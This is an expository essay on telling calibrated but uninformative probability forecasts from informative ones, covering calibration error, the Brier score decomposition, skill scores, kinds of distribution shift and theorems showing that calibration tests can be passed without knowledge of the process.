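# Telling Calibrated but Uninformative Forecasts from Informative Ones under Distribution Shift

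## What calibration, information and distribution shift mean

A probability forecast, whether from a person, a statistical model or a neural network, gives the chance that something will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 20% chance that a patient returns to hospital within a month. A single outcome seldom shows whether 70% was the right number, since it either rains or it does not, so a forecaster has to be judged on many forecasts together. The forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. They are informative if they separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is unlikely, which calibrated forecasts do not always do.

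Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster who has looked this up says "30%" every morning. The forecaster is calibrated, because over the years it rains on 30% of the days that were given a 30% forecast. But the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The base rate is the share of cases in a group in which the event happens (meteorologists call the long-run version "climatology"), and a base-rate forecaster states it for every case. Telling such a forecaster from an informative one is harder under distribution shift, the machine-learning term for a difference between the cases to predict and the cases the forecaster learned from.

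### Calibration and its usual measure

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability they use, events given that probability happen about that often. For example, a forecaster who gives ten events a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated on those ten if seven of them happen.

Models rarely output exactly the same probability twice, so researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities into bins, usually 10, 15 or 20 of them. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes 82 measures of calibration. A common one is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of forecasts. If a model gives 0.8 to half its cases and 0.3 to the rest, and the event happens in 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, the gaps are 0.1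 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05.

A forecaster that always predicts the base rate gets an ECE of zero, which Lane lists first among the measure's drawbacks. If 60% of the examples belong to one class, giving that class 60% on every example produces a perfect ECE. When there are many classes, researchers usually apply the ECE only to the class with the highest predicted probability, and this version can also reach zero with uninformative probabilities. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, describes a deliberately absurd procedure that replaces the model's top probability on every item with the model's average accuracy. The ECE drops to zero and the model picks the same classes as before, but its probabilities no longer distinguish harder items from easier ones.

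### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score compares each forecast with what happened, whereas the ECE compares the stated probabilities in a group of forecasts with how often the event occurred. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in 1950. The modern version is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of a 0.7 probability of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice the modern ones.

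Frederick Sanders, another meteorologist, split the score into two parts, and in 1973 Allan Murphy split it into three. The algebra is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people learning to judge medical images, sets it out step by step. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. For any group, let w be its share of all forecasts, p the probability stated, and q the frequency with which the event happened. A fraction q of the group has squared error (1 − p)², and the remaining 1 − q has squared error p². The group's average is

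q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last step adds and subtracts q². The term (p − q)² is the penalty for forecasting p when the group's frequency is q, and q(1 − q) is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which no choice of p can reduce. The average is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters who want a good score should state the frequency they actually expect. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

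Summing over groups gives

Brier = Σ w(p − q)² + Σ w q(1 − q).

Now bring in the base rate b, which is the weighted average of the group frequencies, Σ wq. The variance of those frequencies around the base rate is Σ w(q − b)² = Σ wq² − b². The second sum above equals b − Σ wq², and substituting for Σ wq² turns it into b(1 − b) − Σ w(q − b)². Hence

Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b),

or, in words, reliability term minus resolution plus uncertainty.

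The reliability term measures miscalibration, so a large value is bad, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequencies differ between the groups into which the forecaster sorts events. If it rains on 80% of the days in one group and 20% of the days in another, the forecaster has told wet days from dry ones to some extent, whatever probabilities he or she assigned to each group. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. It is 0.25 when half of them do, 0.09 when one in ten does, and zero when all or none do.

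The base-rate forecaster has a single group, with w = 1 and p = q = b. Its reliability term and resolution are therefore both (b − b)² = 0, and its Brier score is b(1 − b). Foulley (2021) points out in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* that no other forecaster gets zero on both. A reliability term of zero requires p = q in every group, and a resolution of zero requires q = b in every group, so a forecaster with both must always forecast b.

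*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score, including the logarithmic score, splits into the same three terms as squared error.

If every forecast is a slightly different number, each group holds one case, so every q is 0 or 1 and resolution is at its maximum. A base-rate forecaster could therefore get maximum resolution by forecasting 0.3001, then 0.3002, and so on. Analysts prevent this by putting similar forecasts into common bins before computing the three terms, but the terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score.

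### Three forecasters and a hundred questions

Take 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 30 resolve yes. The base rate is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Forecaster A assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of 100 events. The squared error is 0.49 for each of the 30 events that happen and 0.09 for each of the 70 that do not, so the average, which is the Brier score, is 0.21.

Forecaster B gives a probability of 0.6 on 40 questions, 24 of which resolve yes, and 0.1 on the other 60, 6 of which resolve yes. Both probabilities exactly match the observed frequencies, so the reliability term is zero. Resolution is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.036 + 0.024 = 0.06, and the Brier score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

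Forecaster C sorts the questions into the same groups of 40 and 60 as B but forecasts 1 for the 40 and 0 for the 60. Resolution is again 0.06, because it depends only on the sorting. The reliability term is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.07, and the Brier score is 0.07 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.22.

| Forecaster | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score | Variance of forecasts |
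|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 0.6 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| C: 1 or 0 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.24 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, so a test that measures only calibration scores them equally. Calibration does not make a forecaster informative. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces this observation to work by the statisticians Morris DeGroot, Stephen Fienberg and Philip Dawid between 1979 and 1982.

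C has all of B's information and would get 78 questions right in a yes-or-no quiz, while someone who followed A and always answered no would get 70. C still has a worse Brier score than A because C made its 22 errors with total confidence. Brier wrote in 1950 that anyone who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as two jobs: sorting cases into bins and labelling each bin with a number. B and C sort the questions into the same bins but label them differently. Labels are easier to repair than sorting, since anyone who has the outcomes can replace C's 1 with 0.6 and C's 0 with 0.1, which turns C into B. Relabelling cannot turn A into B, because A put all the questions in one bin. Resolution depends only on the sorting, so a forecaster who says 0 before every event that happens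 and 1 before every event that does not has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible Brier score.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the terms are also differences between scores, and the scores of A, B and C are enough to calculate them here. C's reliability term is how much relabelling would improve its score, which is C's score minus B's, or 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07. C's resolution is how much better the relabelled forecasts score than the base rate, which is A's score minus B's, or 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06. Uncertainty is A's score, 0.21.

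Real people can look much like C. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous white blood cells, and half of the cells were cancerous. Nearly half of their early answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. Across the experiment's three groups, the average reliability term was at first 0.062 to 0.067 and the average resolution 0.047 to 0.059, so on those averages a participant would have done slightly better by answering 50% every time. One group then practised while seeing an AI model's cautious probabilities. When its members later worked without the model, they had improved mostly in calibration. Their reliability term had fallen to 0.041, while their resolution had risen by only 0.010, a gain that could not be distinguished from the other groups' gains.

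### The skill score

Whether a Brier score of 0.15 is good depends on how hard the questions were. The skill score deals with this by comparing the forecaster with a reference forecast, some simple forecast that anyone could have made:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score).

With A as the reference, B's skill score is 1 − 0.15/0.21 = 0.29, which means that B's score is 29% lower than A's. A gets zero by definition, and C gets −0.05. When the reference is the base rate of the same questions, Murphy's formula reduces the skill score to (resolution − reliability term) ÷ uncertainty. A forecaster therefore beats the base rate only if resolution is larger than the reliability term, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats this as the condition for a forecast to be useful at all. Other references are possible, and the plain base rate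 is often too easy to beat when outcomes follow a season or a trend.

Foulley's football data show that forecasts with the same Brier score can differ greatly in skill. A simple statistical model gave probabilities for 384 group-stage matches of the Champions League, Europe's main club competition. Its Brier score was 0.1849 for both home wins and draws. Home teams won 43% of the matches, which makes the uncertainty 0.2458 and the skill score about 0.25. Only 25% of the matches were draws, which makes the uncertainty 0.1875 and the skill score 0.014. On draws, the model was little better than a base-rate forecaster.

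### Sharpness

Sharpness is how far the stated probabilities spread from their own average, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster who moves between 0.1 and 0.6 is sharper than one who moves between 0.25 and 0.35. Meteorologists often show sharpness as a histogram of the forecasts. In *Skill and reliability of seasonal forecasts for the Chinese energy sector* (2017), a strong peak at the base rate indicates that the system mostly repeats climatology.

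If we measure sharpness as the variance of the forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's sharpness equals its resolution. Calibration means p = q in every group, so the average forecast Σ wp equals Σ wq, which is the base rate b. The variance of the forecasts is therefore Σ w(p − b)² = Σ w(q − b)², which is the resolution. For example, B's forecasts have variance 0.06, the same as B's resolution.

If a forecaster is miscalibrated, the variance of its forecasts need not equal its resolution. C's forecasts average 0.4 and have a variance of 0.24, four times C's resolution, and the excess reflects overconfidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* also proves that, for any forecaster, resolution is the variance the forecasts would have if each group's forecast were replaced with that group's observed frequency. Sharpness can be computed without outcomes, but it can stand in for information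 only when the forecaster is already known to be calibrated.

Resolution reduces a forecaster's information to one number, so two forecasters with equal resolution can differ in how useful they are for a particular decision. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* constructs two calibrated systems with a base rate of one half and an identical resolution of 1/12. The first forecasts 0 for a sixth of the cases, 1 for another sixth and 0.5 for the rest. The second forecasts about 0.21 for half the cases and about 0.79 for the other half. A doctor who treats whenever the chance of disease exceeds 25% does better with the first system (an expected benefit of 0.292 against 0.269, on the paper's scale), while a doctor who treats above 50% does better with the second (0.144 against 0.083). If resolution is zero, the forecasts don't separate higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones, so they don't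 improve any decision.

The vocabulary varies between authors. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses "sharpness" for the variance of outcomes within the groups. Foster and Hart call that quantity "refinement", while Foulley uses "refinement" for the variance of the forecasts.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The discussion so far has covered one fixed set of questions, but a forecaster learns from one set of cases and then meets another. If x is what the forecaster can see of a case and y is the outcome, distribution shift is any difference between the two sets in the joint distribution of x and y. Researchers classify shifts by which part of this distribution changes and which part stays the same.

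In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes while the chance of the event for a given case stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to recognise sentiment in posts on one social network and then applied to posts from another. The second network has different kinds of posts, but a given post is as likely to express anger on either.

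In label shift, the base rate changes, but cases with the same outcome look the same as before. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies lung X-rays when a pandemic arrives. Many more patients have pneumonia, but infected lungs look the same as they did before the pandemic.

In concept shift, the chance of the event for a given case changes. This can happen when the event depends on a frame of reference. For example, the same household income can be above average in one country and below average in another.

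Label shift also changes the probability of an outcome for a given case, which makes it easy to confuse with concept shift. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has it with probability 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If four in ten have it, the probability rises to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.06), or 84%. Unlike concept shift, label shift also changes the mix of images, since more of them now show the shadow. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* defines concept shift as a change in the outcomes alone, with the mix of cases staying exactly the same.

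The kind of shift to expect depends partly on the direction of cause and effect. According to Moreo, covariate shift is typical when a model predicts effects from causes, and label shift is typical when it predicts causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. Several kinds of shift can occur together.

Calibration is specific to a set of cases, and Moreo notes that a classifier calibrated on one set is unlikely to stay calibrated on a different one. The same applies to A, the base-rate forecaster, which was calibrated because its forecast of 0.3 matched the base rate of the questions it answered. Brier observed that a forecaster does not know this rate in advance and has to estimate it from the past. If A had carried over a base rate of 0.2 from earlier questions, its reliability term would have been 0.01 and its Brier score 0.22, with resolution still at zero.

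The question is whether we can tell a forecaster like A from one like B when the cases to predict differ from those they learned from. One answer is that calibration tests cannot separate them, because a forecaster can be calibrated without any knowledge of the process that generates the outcomes, as *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes. Another is that scoring can. Foster and Hart argue that the Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster sorts the cases, and that a forecaster who sorts nothing cannot score better than by always forecasting the base rate.

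## The case that calibration tests cannot identify an uninformed forecaster

Economists who study how to test experts have proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test in any climate. Their results concern forecasts made in sequence, like a daily chance of rain, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. The results hold for any process that produces the outcomes, so they cover every kind of distribution shift that can happen over time, including base rates that drift or jump and old patterns that reverse.

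### What a forecaster who knows the process can expect

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who has a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes. Each day's forecast is the probability of rain given everything seen so far. Someone else then picks a set of test days, by any rule that uses only information available before each day's outcome. The set might be every day, every Monday, or the days with a forecast close to 30%. Dawid proved that if the set grows without limit, the gap between its average forecast and its share of rainy days shrinks to zero, with probability one according to the forecaster's own beliefs. Applying this result separately to the days with forecasts near 30%, those near 40%, and so on gives ordinary calibration.

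The proof uses each day's error, the outcome minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's beliefs, this error has an expected value of zero given the past, so positive and negative errors cancel in the long run, whichever days the rule picks. If those beliefs match the real process, the errors really do cancel. A "true expert", the literature's name for someone who knows the real process, is practically certain to pass a long calibration test, which the tester can run without knowing any meteorology.

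Dawid also saw that a forecaster can pass the simple test while ignoring a pattern in the weather. In one of his examples, the forecaster thinks that every day has the same unknown chance of rain and, after r rainy days out of n, forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2). These forecasts are calibrated whenever the frequency of rain converges. Suppose that rain follows 65% of wet days and 15% of dry days. It then rains on 30% of days overall, the forecasts approach 30%, and the forecaster passes the simple test. The forecaster would fail a test on only the days that follow rain, since it rains on 65% of them.

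A calibration test can even rate the less informed of two forecasters higher. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) imagine weather that strictly alternates between dry and wet days. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, while one who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day is not, even though the second has the better Brier score (0.01 versus 0.25).

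### Why no fixed rule always passes

Dawid wondered whether any set of beliefs could guarantee calibration on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. If a rule turns the past into a single forecast, an opponent who knows the rule can work out tomorrow's forecast and choose the weather so that the forecasts are miscalibrated. Oakes's opponent sets the true chance of rain based on the forecast, but never equal to it. When the forecaster says 30%, for instance, it rains 80% of the time.

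Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a simpler opponent, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The frequency of rain is then 100% after forecasts below 50% and 0% after all others, so every forecast the rule uses is off by at least 50 points. A guarantee for every sequence has to cover this one, even though no real climate behaves this way.

### How a forecaster who knows nothing passes

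*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) got around the obstacle by letting the forecaster randomise. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the whole past but cannot see the random draw (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*). Under these rules the forecaster can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired, on any sequence. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), many editors rejected the paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

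The simplest version, from the lecture slides *Calibration and Approachability*, by Pomatto, has only two permitted forecasts, 25% and 75%. The forecaster passes if it rains on at most half of the "25%" days and at least half of the "75%" days, which keeps each frequency within 25 points of its forecast. To manage this, the forecaster keeps two running totals:

- the excess E, which is the number of rainy "25%" days minus half of all "25%" days;
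- the deficit D, which is half of all "75%" days minus the number of rainy "75%" days.

A positive D means the "75%" forecasts have a poor record, and a positive E means the same for the "25%" forecasts. If D is zero or negative, the forecaster says 75%. If D is positive but E is not, the forecaster says 25%. If both are positive, the forecaster chooses at random, saying 25% with probability D/(D + E) and 75% with probability E/(D + E), so the forecast with the worse record comes up less often.

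To see why this works, let S be E² + D², counting a total only when it is positive. Suppose E is 6 and D is 3, so S is 45, and the forecaster says 25% with probability 1/3 and 75% with probability 2/3. If it rains, a forecast of 25% raises E to 6.5 and adds 6.25 to S, while a forecast of 75% lowers D to 2.5 and subtracts 2.75. The expected change is 6.25/3 − 2 × 2.75/3 = 0.25. If it stays dry, a forecast of 25% subtracts 5.75 and a forecast of 75% adds 3.25. The expected change is again 0.25, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing rain over dry weather.

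The same happens for any positive E and D. Rain changes S by E + ¼ after a forecast of 25% and by −D + ¼ after a forecast of 75%. Weighting these changes by D/(D + E) and E/(D + E) cancels the E and D terms, leaving ¼. In dry weather the signs of those terms reverse, and the result is again ¼. When one total is zero or negative, the forecaster uses the forecast that total belongs to. The total can then rise to at most ½, which adds at most ¼ to S. So S grows by at most ¼ a day on average. After T days its expected value is at most T/4, so neither total's expected value exceeds √T/2. As a share of all days, that is 1/(2√T), or half a percentage point after 10,000 days, and it keeps shrinking as T grows.

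Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, does the same with a fine grid. He divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and lets the forecaster state only their midpoints. If the frequency of rain for some midpoint lies inside its own interval, the forecaster uses that midpoint. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring midpoints where the frequency of rain is above the interval for the lower one and below the interval for the upper one. They must exist because the frequency can't be below the lowest interval or above the highest, so the error changes direction somewhere in between. The forecaster then randomises between those two neighbours, and Foster notes that this hides only the last digit of the forecast.

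This arithmetic does not predict tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting", because each forecast serves to correct the record of earlier ones. The forecaster can stay within the permitted error while barely responding to a change of climate. Suppose it rains at random on 30% of days for 1,000 days and then on 70% of days for another 1,000. The two-forecast rule soon settles on 25% and builds up a large negative E, which takes roughly 1,000 days of the wetter climate to cancel. The forecaster says 25% on nearly all of the 2,000 days, and the frequency of rain on those days climbs from 30% to about 50%, which is still just within the permitted range. A finer grid tolerates smaller errors and would force an earlier change.

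Hart's proof is less concrete but shows why the theorem is true. Hart treats forecasting as a game against a player called Nature, who chooses the weather. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including any randomisation, they could pass by announcing each day's true chance of rain, rounded to the grid. So every strategy of Nature has a good reply. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game where players can randomise, if there is a good reply to each strategy, then there is a single strategy that does as well against all of them. Hart also shows that N³ forecasts are enough for an expected gap of at most 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for a gap of 10 percentage points and a million for one point.

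The forecaster does not need to randomise if the test blends nearby forecasts smoothly. Ordinary calibration tests score forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% separately, which an opponent can exploit by making it rain only when the forecast is below 50%. Under a smoothed test, a forecaster who alternates between the two looks well calibrated, because it rains on half of those days. Foster and Hart prove that with such smoothing a deterministic method can guarantee calibration on every sequence.

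### From calibration to almost any test

Adding more checks, as Dawid did with the days after rain, helps against a particular lazy forecaster but doesn't remove the problem. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that one randomised method can pass any countable list of such checks on every sequence. The list can include every check that a computer program could carry out, as Foster and Vohra point out in their survey. Changing the measure of the gap doesn't help either. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that any method guaranteeing calibration under squared error also guarantees it under every bounded proper score.

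Alvaro Sandroni had a more general result, also from 2003, which is not about calibration in particular. Take any test that compares forecasts with outcomes and meets two conditions:

- It gives a verdict after a fixed number of periods.
- Whatever the true process is, an expert who forecasts according to it passes with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 5%.

Under these conditions, a randomised method that needs no knowledge of the process can pass with probability as close to 1 − ε as desired, on every sequence of outcomes. The proof uses the minimax theorem again. If Nature picks a process at random, the resulting mixture is itself a process, so a forecaster who knew the mixture could announce it and would pass by the second condition. That condition protects true experts, but it also makes it possible for an uninformed forecaster to pass.

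*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example of a test that compares a forecaster's probabilities with a reference forecast. The forecaster announces a probability for every possible history of the next n days, and passes if the history that occurs was more likely under those probabilities than under the reference. Suppose the reference is a fair coin and n is 10, so there are 1,024 histories. An uninformed forecaster picks one at random, gives it zero probability, and spreads its probability evenly over the rest. Every other history is now 1,024/1,023 times as likely as under the reference, so the forecaster fails only if the chosen history occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

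The winning margin is tiny, and a tester could require a larger one, such as making the observed history at least 20 times as likely as the reference does. If the outcomes really come from the reference, no theory has more than a 1-in-20 chance of meeting that requirement. But an expert who correctly announced the reference would always fail this stricter test, so it violates Sandroni's second condition.

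Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, dropped the fixed deadline. Their tests can take any length of time to reject a forecaster and may never declare a pass. They must still be unlikely to reject a true expert, and a rejection on a given day cannot depend on what the forecaster would have said on later days under any course of events. An ignorant forecaster can again pass with high probability on every sequence of outcomes. This result covers any test that uses only daily forecasts and outcomes and rejects in finite time.

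Eran Shmaya extended the result in the same year to tests that use an infinite record and need not reject in finite time. In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) state the condition that a test's verdict depends only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. For such a test, if a true expert passes with probability 1 − ε under every process, an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability arbitrarily close to that.

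### Tests that can catch an ignorant forecaster

Each way to avoid this problem drops one of these conditions. For example, a tester can ask for the complete theory on the first day, including forecasts for futures that may never happen. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that rarely rejects the true theory and that no randomised strategy is guaranteed to pass.

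Pomatto explains a simple version with swans, but rain works equally well. For each theory, the tester finds a number n such that the theory gives a probability below ε to rain on each of the first n days, followed eventually by a dry day. The forecaster fails if that happens. For a theory of independent days with a 30% chance of rain and ε of 5%, n is 3, since 0.3³ is 2.7%. A true expert fails with a probability below ε. An ignorant forecaster might pick at random from a finite list of theories. If it rains for as many days as the largest n on that list and then stops, every theory on the list fails.

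Such tests are hard to use. The swan test rejects a forecaster only after an unbroken run of rain from the first day, and an ignorant forecaster can choose theories for which that run must be enormously long. More elaborate versions reject each strategy on a wider set of sequences, but Foster and Vohra warn that rejection can still take an extremely long time.

A tester can also accept only theories from a known class, and so fail some true experts. Suppose everyone agrees that each day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others. The forecaster must then state one number on the first day and repeat it every day, and passes if it equals the long-run frequency of rain. Someone who doesn't know the number has to guess. Pomatto finds the general condition for tests that decide in finite time. An observer who is unsure which theory in the class is correct would forecast from an average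 over them. The class is testable if, for some way of averaging, these forecasts are far from those of every theory in the class. The constant-chance class meets this condition because the observer's forecasts change as evidence comes in, while each permitted theory's forecasts stay the same.

Slightly enlarging the class of processes can make a finite test impossible. Sandroni and Shmaya consider all processes in which the order of outcomes doesn't matter. This class contains the observer's average, so an ignorant forecaster can announce it and no finite test works, although a test on an infinite record does. Assumptions about distribution shift also restrict the class of processes, since covariate shift and label shift each hold one part of the process fixed. A tester who relies on such an assumption may be able to expose an ignorant forecaster, but will wrongly reject a true expert if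 the shift is of another kind.

Limits on computing power can also help a test identify an uninformed forecaster. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a fast test in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors, so an uninformed forecaster can pass only if it can factor such numbers. These limits don't help calibration tests, because a forecaster can fake calibration with simple arithmetic.

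The most practical solution is to compare forecasters. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose "cross-calibration", which groups days by the combination of forecasts that all the forecasters made. If one forecaster says 40% and another says 30% on the same days, the event's frequency on those days can't match both. In the earlier example of a hundred questions, the base-rate forecaster A fails this test because the event happens 60% of the time on the 40 questions where A says 30% and B says 60%.

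Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert passes this test with probability one, whatever the other forecasters do. When a true expert is present, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a topologically small set of true processes. A topologically small set is a countable union of sets that each leave gaps everywhere, and it need not be improbable.

The guarantee is weaker when no forecaster is a true expert. An ignorant forecaster who knows the others' strategies can still pass. If two ignorant forecasters don't coordinate their random draws, a stricter version of the test prevents both from passing, except on a topologically small set of sequences. This version also fails some true experts, such as one whose correct forecasts approach the boundary between two intervals without reaching it. Foster and Vohra report a proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that if a comparative test almost never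 rejects a true expert, forecasters can independently invent theories that pass it when none of them knows the truth, whatever the data turn out to be.

Cross-calibration also shows that these tests check whether a forecaster is a true expert, who knows every probability exactly, and not whether the forecaster is informative, which requires only some knowledge. Forecaster C sorts the questions as well as B but gives forecasts of 1 and 0, and so fails along with A. B passes when tested alongside A and C, but would fail against someone who could split B's groups further.

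### Models that were not built to pass

Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, describes the field as "strategic hypothesis testing", but an image classifier does not act strategically. The theorems show that some uninformed method passes, not that a given uninformed model will. Sandroni and Shmaya themselves call the impossibility results conceptual, since they prove that cheating methods exist without showing how to build them. Calibration tests are an exception, because Foster's method for passing them can be written in a few lines.

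That method also needs to see outcomes as it forecasts. A model that stops learning after training and then meets a new population cannot use outcomes to correct its forecasts, so Foster and Vohra's theorem does not guarantee its calibration. A frozen base-rate forecaster, for example, cannot detect that its rate is outdated. If a frozen model stays calibrated through a large shift, that is better evidence that it is informed than the theorem alone would suggest. Similarly, Feinberg and Stewart prove that any fixed, non-random forecaster is calibrated only on a topologically small set of sequences.

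But a small set in this sense can contain everything that is likely to happen. For a forecaster who always says 50%, the set consists of the sequences in which about half of the outcomes are yes, and a fair coin produces one of those with probability one. Without any strategy for passing the test, a frozen base-rate forecaster stays calibrated through any shift that leaves the base rate unchanged, even if everything else about the cases changes.

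Many developers also watch the outcomes and adjust their models' probabilities when the frequencies drift, which puts model and developers together in roughly the position of Foster and Vohra's forecaster. In 1982, Dawid described how people modify or discard a medical diagnosis system tuned on a set of patients once it is clearly miscalibrated. The systems that remain in use will tend to be calibrated whether or not they are informative. Foster and Hart similarly remark that the good calibration of human forecasters and election sites is unsurprising, because calibration is easy to achieve even without consciously trying.

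Some of these remedies apply to models better than others. Non-manipulable tests work partly because an ignorant expert who fears the worst case declines to take them, as Pomatto explains, but a model doesn't decide whether to take a test. However, a tester can run a model on invented histories to get forecasts for futures that never happened, which is difficult with a human expert. Comparing forecasters applies best, since it needs only a second set of forecasts for the same cases. In their survey, Foster and Vohra recommend proper scores for comparing forecasters but not for judging one alone, because the tester would have to know in advance how good a score the true process allows. Foster and Hart also want the Brier score to replace the calibration score as the test of expertise.

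## The case that scoring against a base rate can identify one

The theorems about ignorant forecasters cover only tests that a true expert almost always passes. Scoring against the base rate is not such a test, because if rain has an independent 50% chance every day, a true expert does no better than a base-rate forecaster. Foster and Hart point out that no forecasting method can get a long-run Brier score below 0.25 in that case, so ignorant forecasters can't beat the base rate either.

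Beating the base rate is good evidence that a forecaster has information, because a forecaster with no resolution can do it only by luck. Failing to beat it is weaker evidence that a forecaster has none. In the hundred-question example, forecaster C sorts the questions exactly as B does but has a skill score of −0.05. To find out whether a forecaster knows anything, a tester has to assess the sorting separately from the probabilities assigned.

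### The sharpness principle

In 2007 Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery proposed that probability forecasts should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Among forecasters whose probabilities match the observed frequencies, the best is the one whose probabilities spread furthest from their average. A forecaster who always gives the base rate has zero sharpness, and so ranks last among calibrated forecasters.

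For the Brier score, the principle follows from Murphy's formula. A calibrated forecaster's sharpness equals its resolution, so its Brier score is uncertainty minus sharpness. B therefore scores better than A, which always forecasts 0.3 and so has zero sharpness.

Calibration has to come before sharpness because anyone can make sharp forecasts. C's forecasts have four times the variance of B's, and a base-rate forecaster could make its own forecasts sharper by adding random noise to the base rate. But those forecasts would be miscalibrated, because the event would still happen 30% of the time whatever the forecast was.

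Real forecasters are rarely exactly calibrated, and the principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration gives no rate at which sharpness makes up for miscalibration. Under the Brier score, an extra 0.01 of resolution cancels an extra 0.01 in the reliability term, so a miscalibrated forecaster with enough resolution can score better than a perfectly calibrated one.

### Where calibration measures favour the less informative forecasts

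Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine asking "Will this cardinal become Pope?" about each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave. A base-rate forecaster gives each cardinal 1%, which is perfectly calibrated because one of the 100 is elected. A more discerning forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%, and none of the other 95 does. The discerning forecaster is therefore miscalibrated, with an ECE of about 0.01 compared with zero for the base-rate forecaster.

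The Brier scores reverse the order. The base-rate forecaster gets 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The discerning forecaster's squared errors are 0.81 for the winner, 0.01 for each of the four other front-runners and 0.000025 for each of the rest. They total about 0.852, or 0.0085 per question, which gives a skill score of 0.14. In Murphy's terms, the discerning forecaster's reliability is 0.0005 and resolution is 0.0019. The logarithmic score, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two more clearly, at 0.056 for the base-rate forecaster and 0.032 for the discerning one (lower is better). Their accuracy is identical, at 99 of the 100 questions, because neither puts any cardinal above 50%.

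The miscalibration in this example arises partly because there is only one conclave. The observed frequency for the five front-runners had to be 20% if one of them won or 0% if none did, so it could not have been 10%. Over many conclaves in which the front-runners won half the time, the same 10% forecasts would be calibrated. A single conclave is also weak evidence that the discerning forecaster is informative. If an outsider had won, that forecaster would have scored 0.0104, slightly worse than the base rate.

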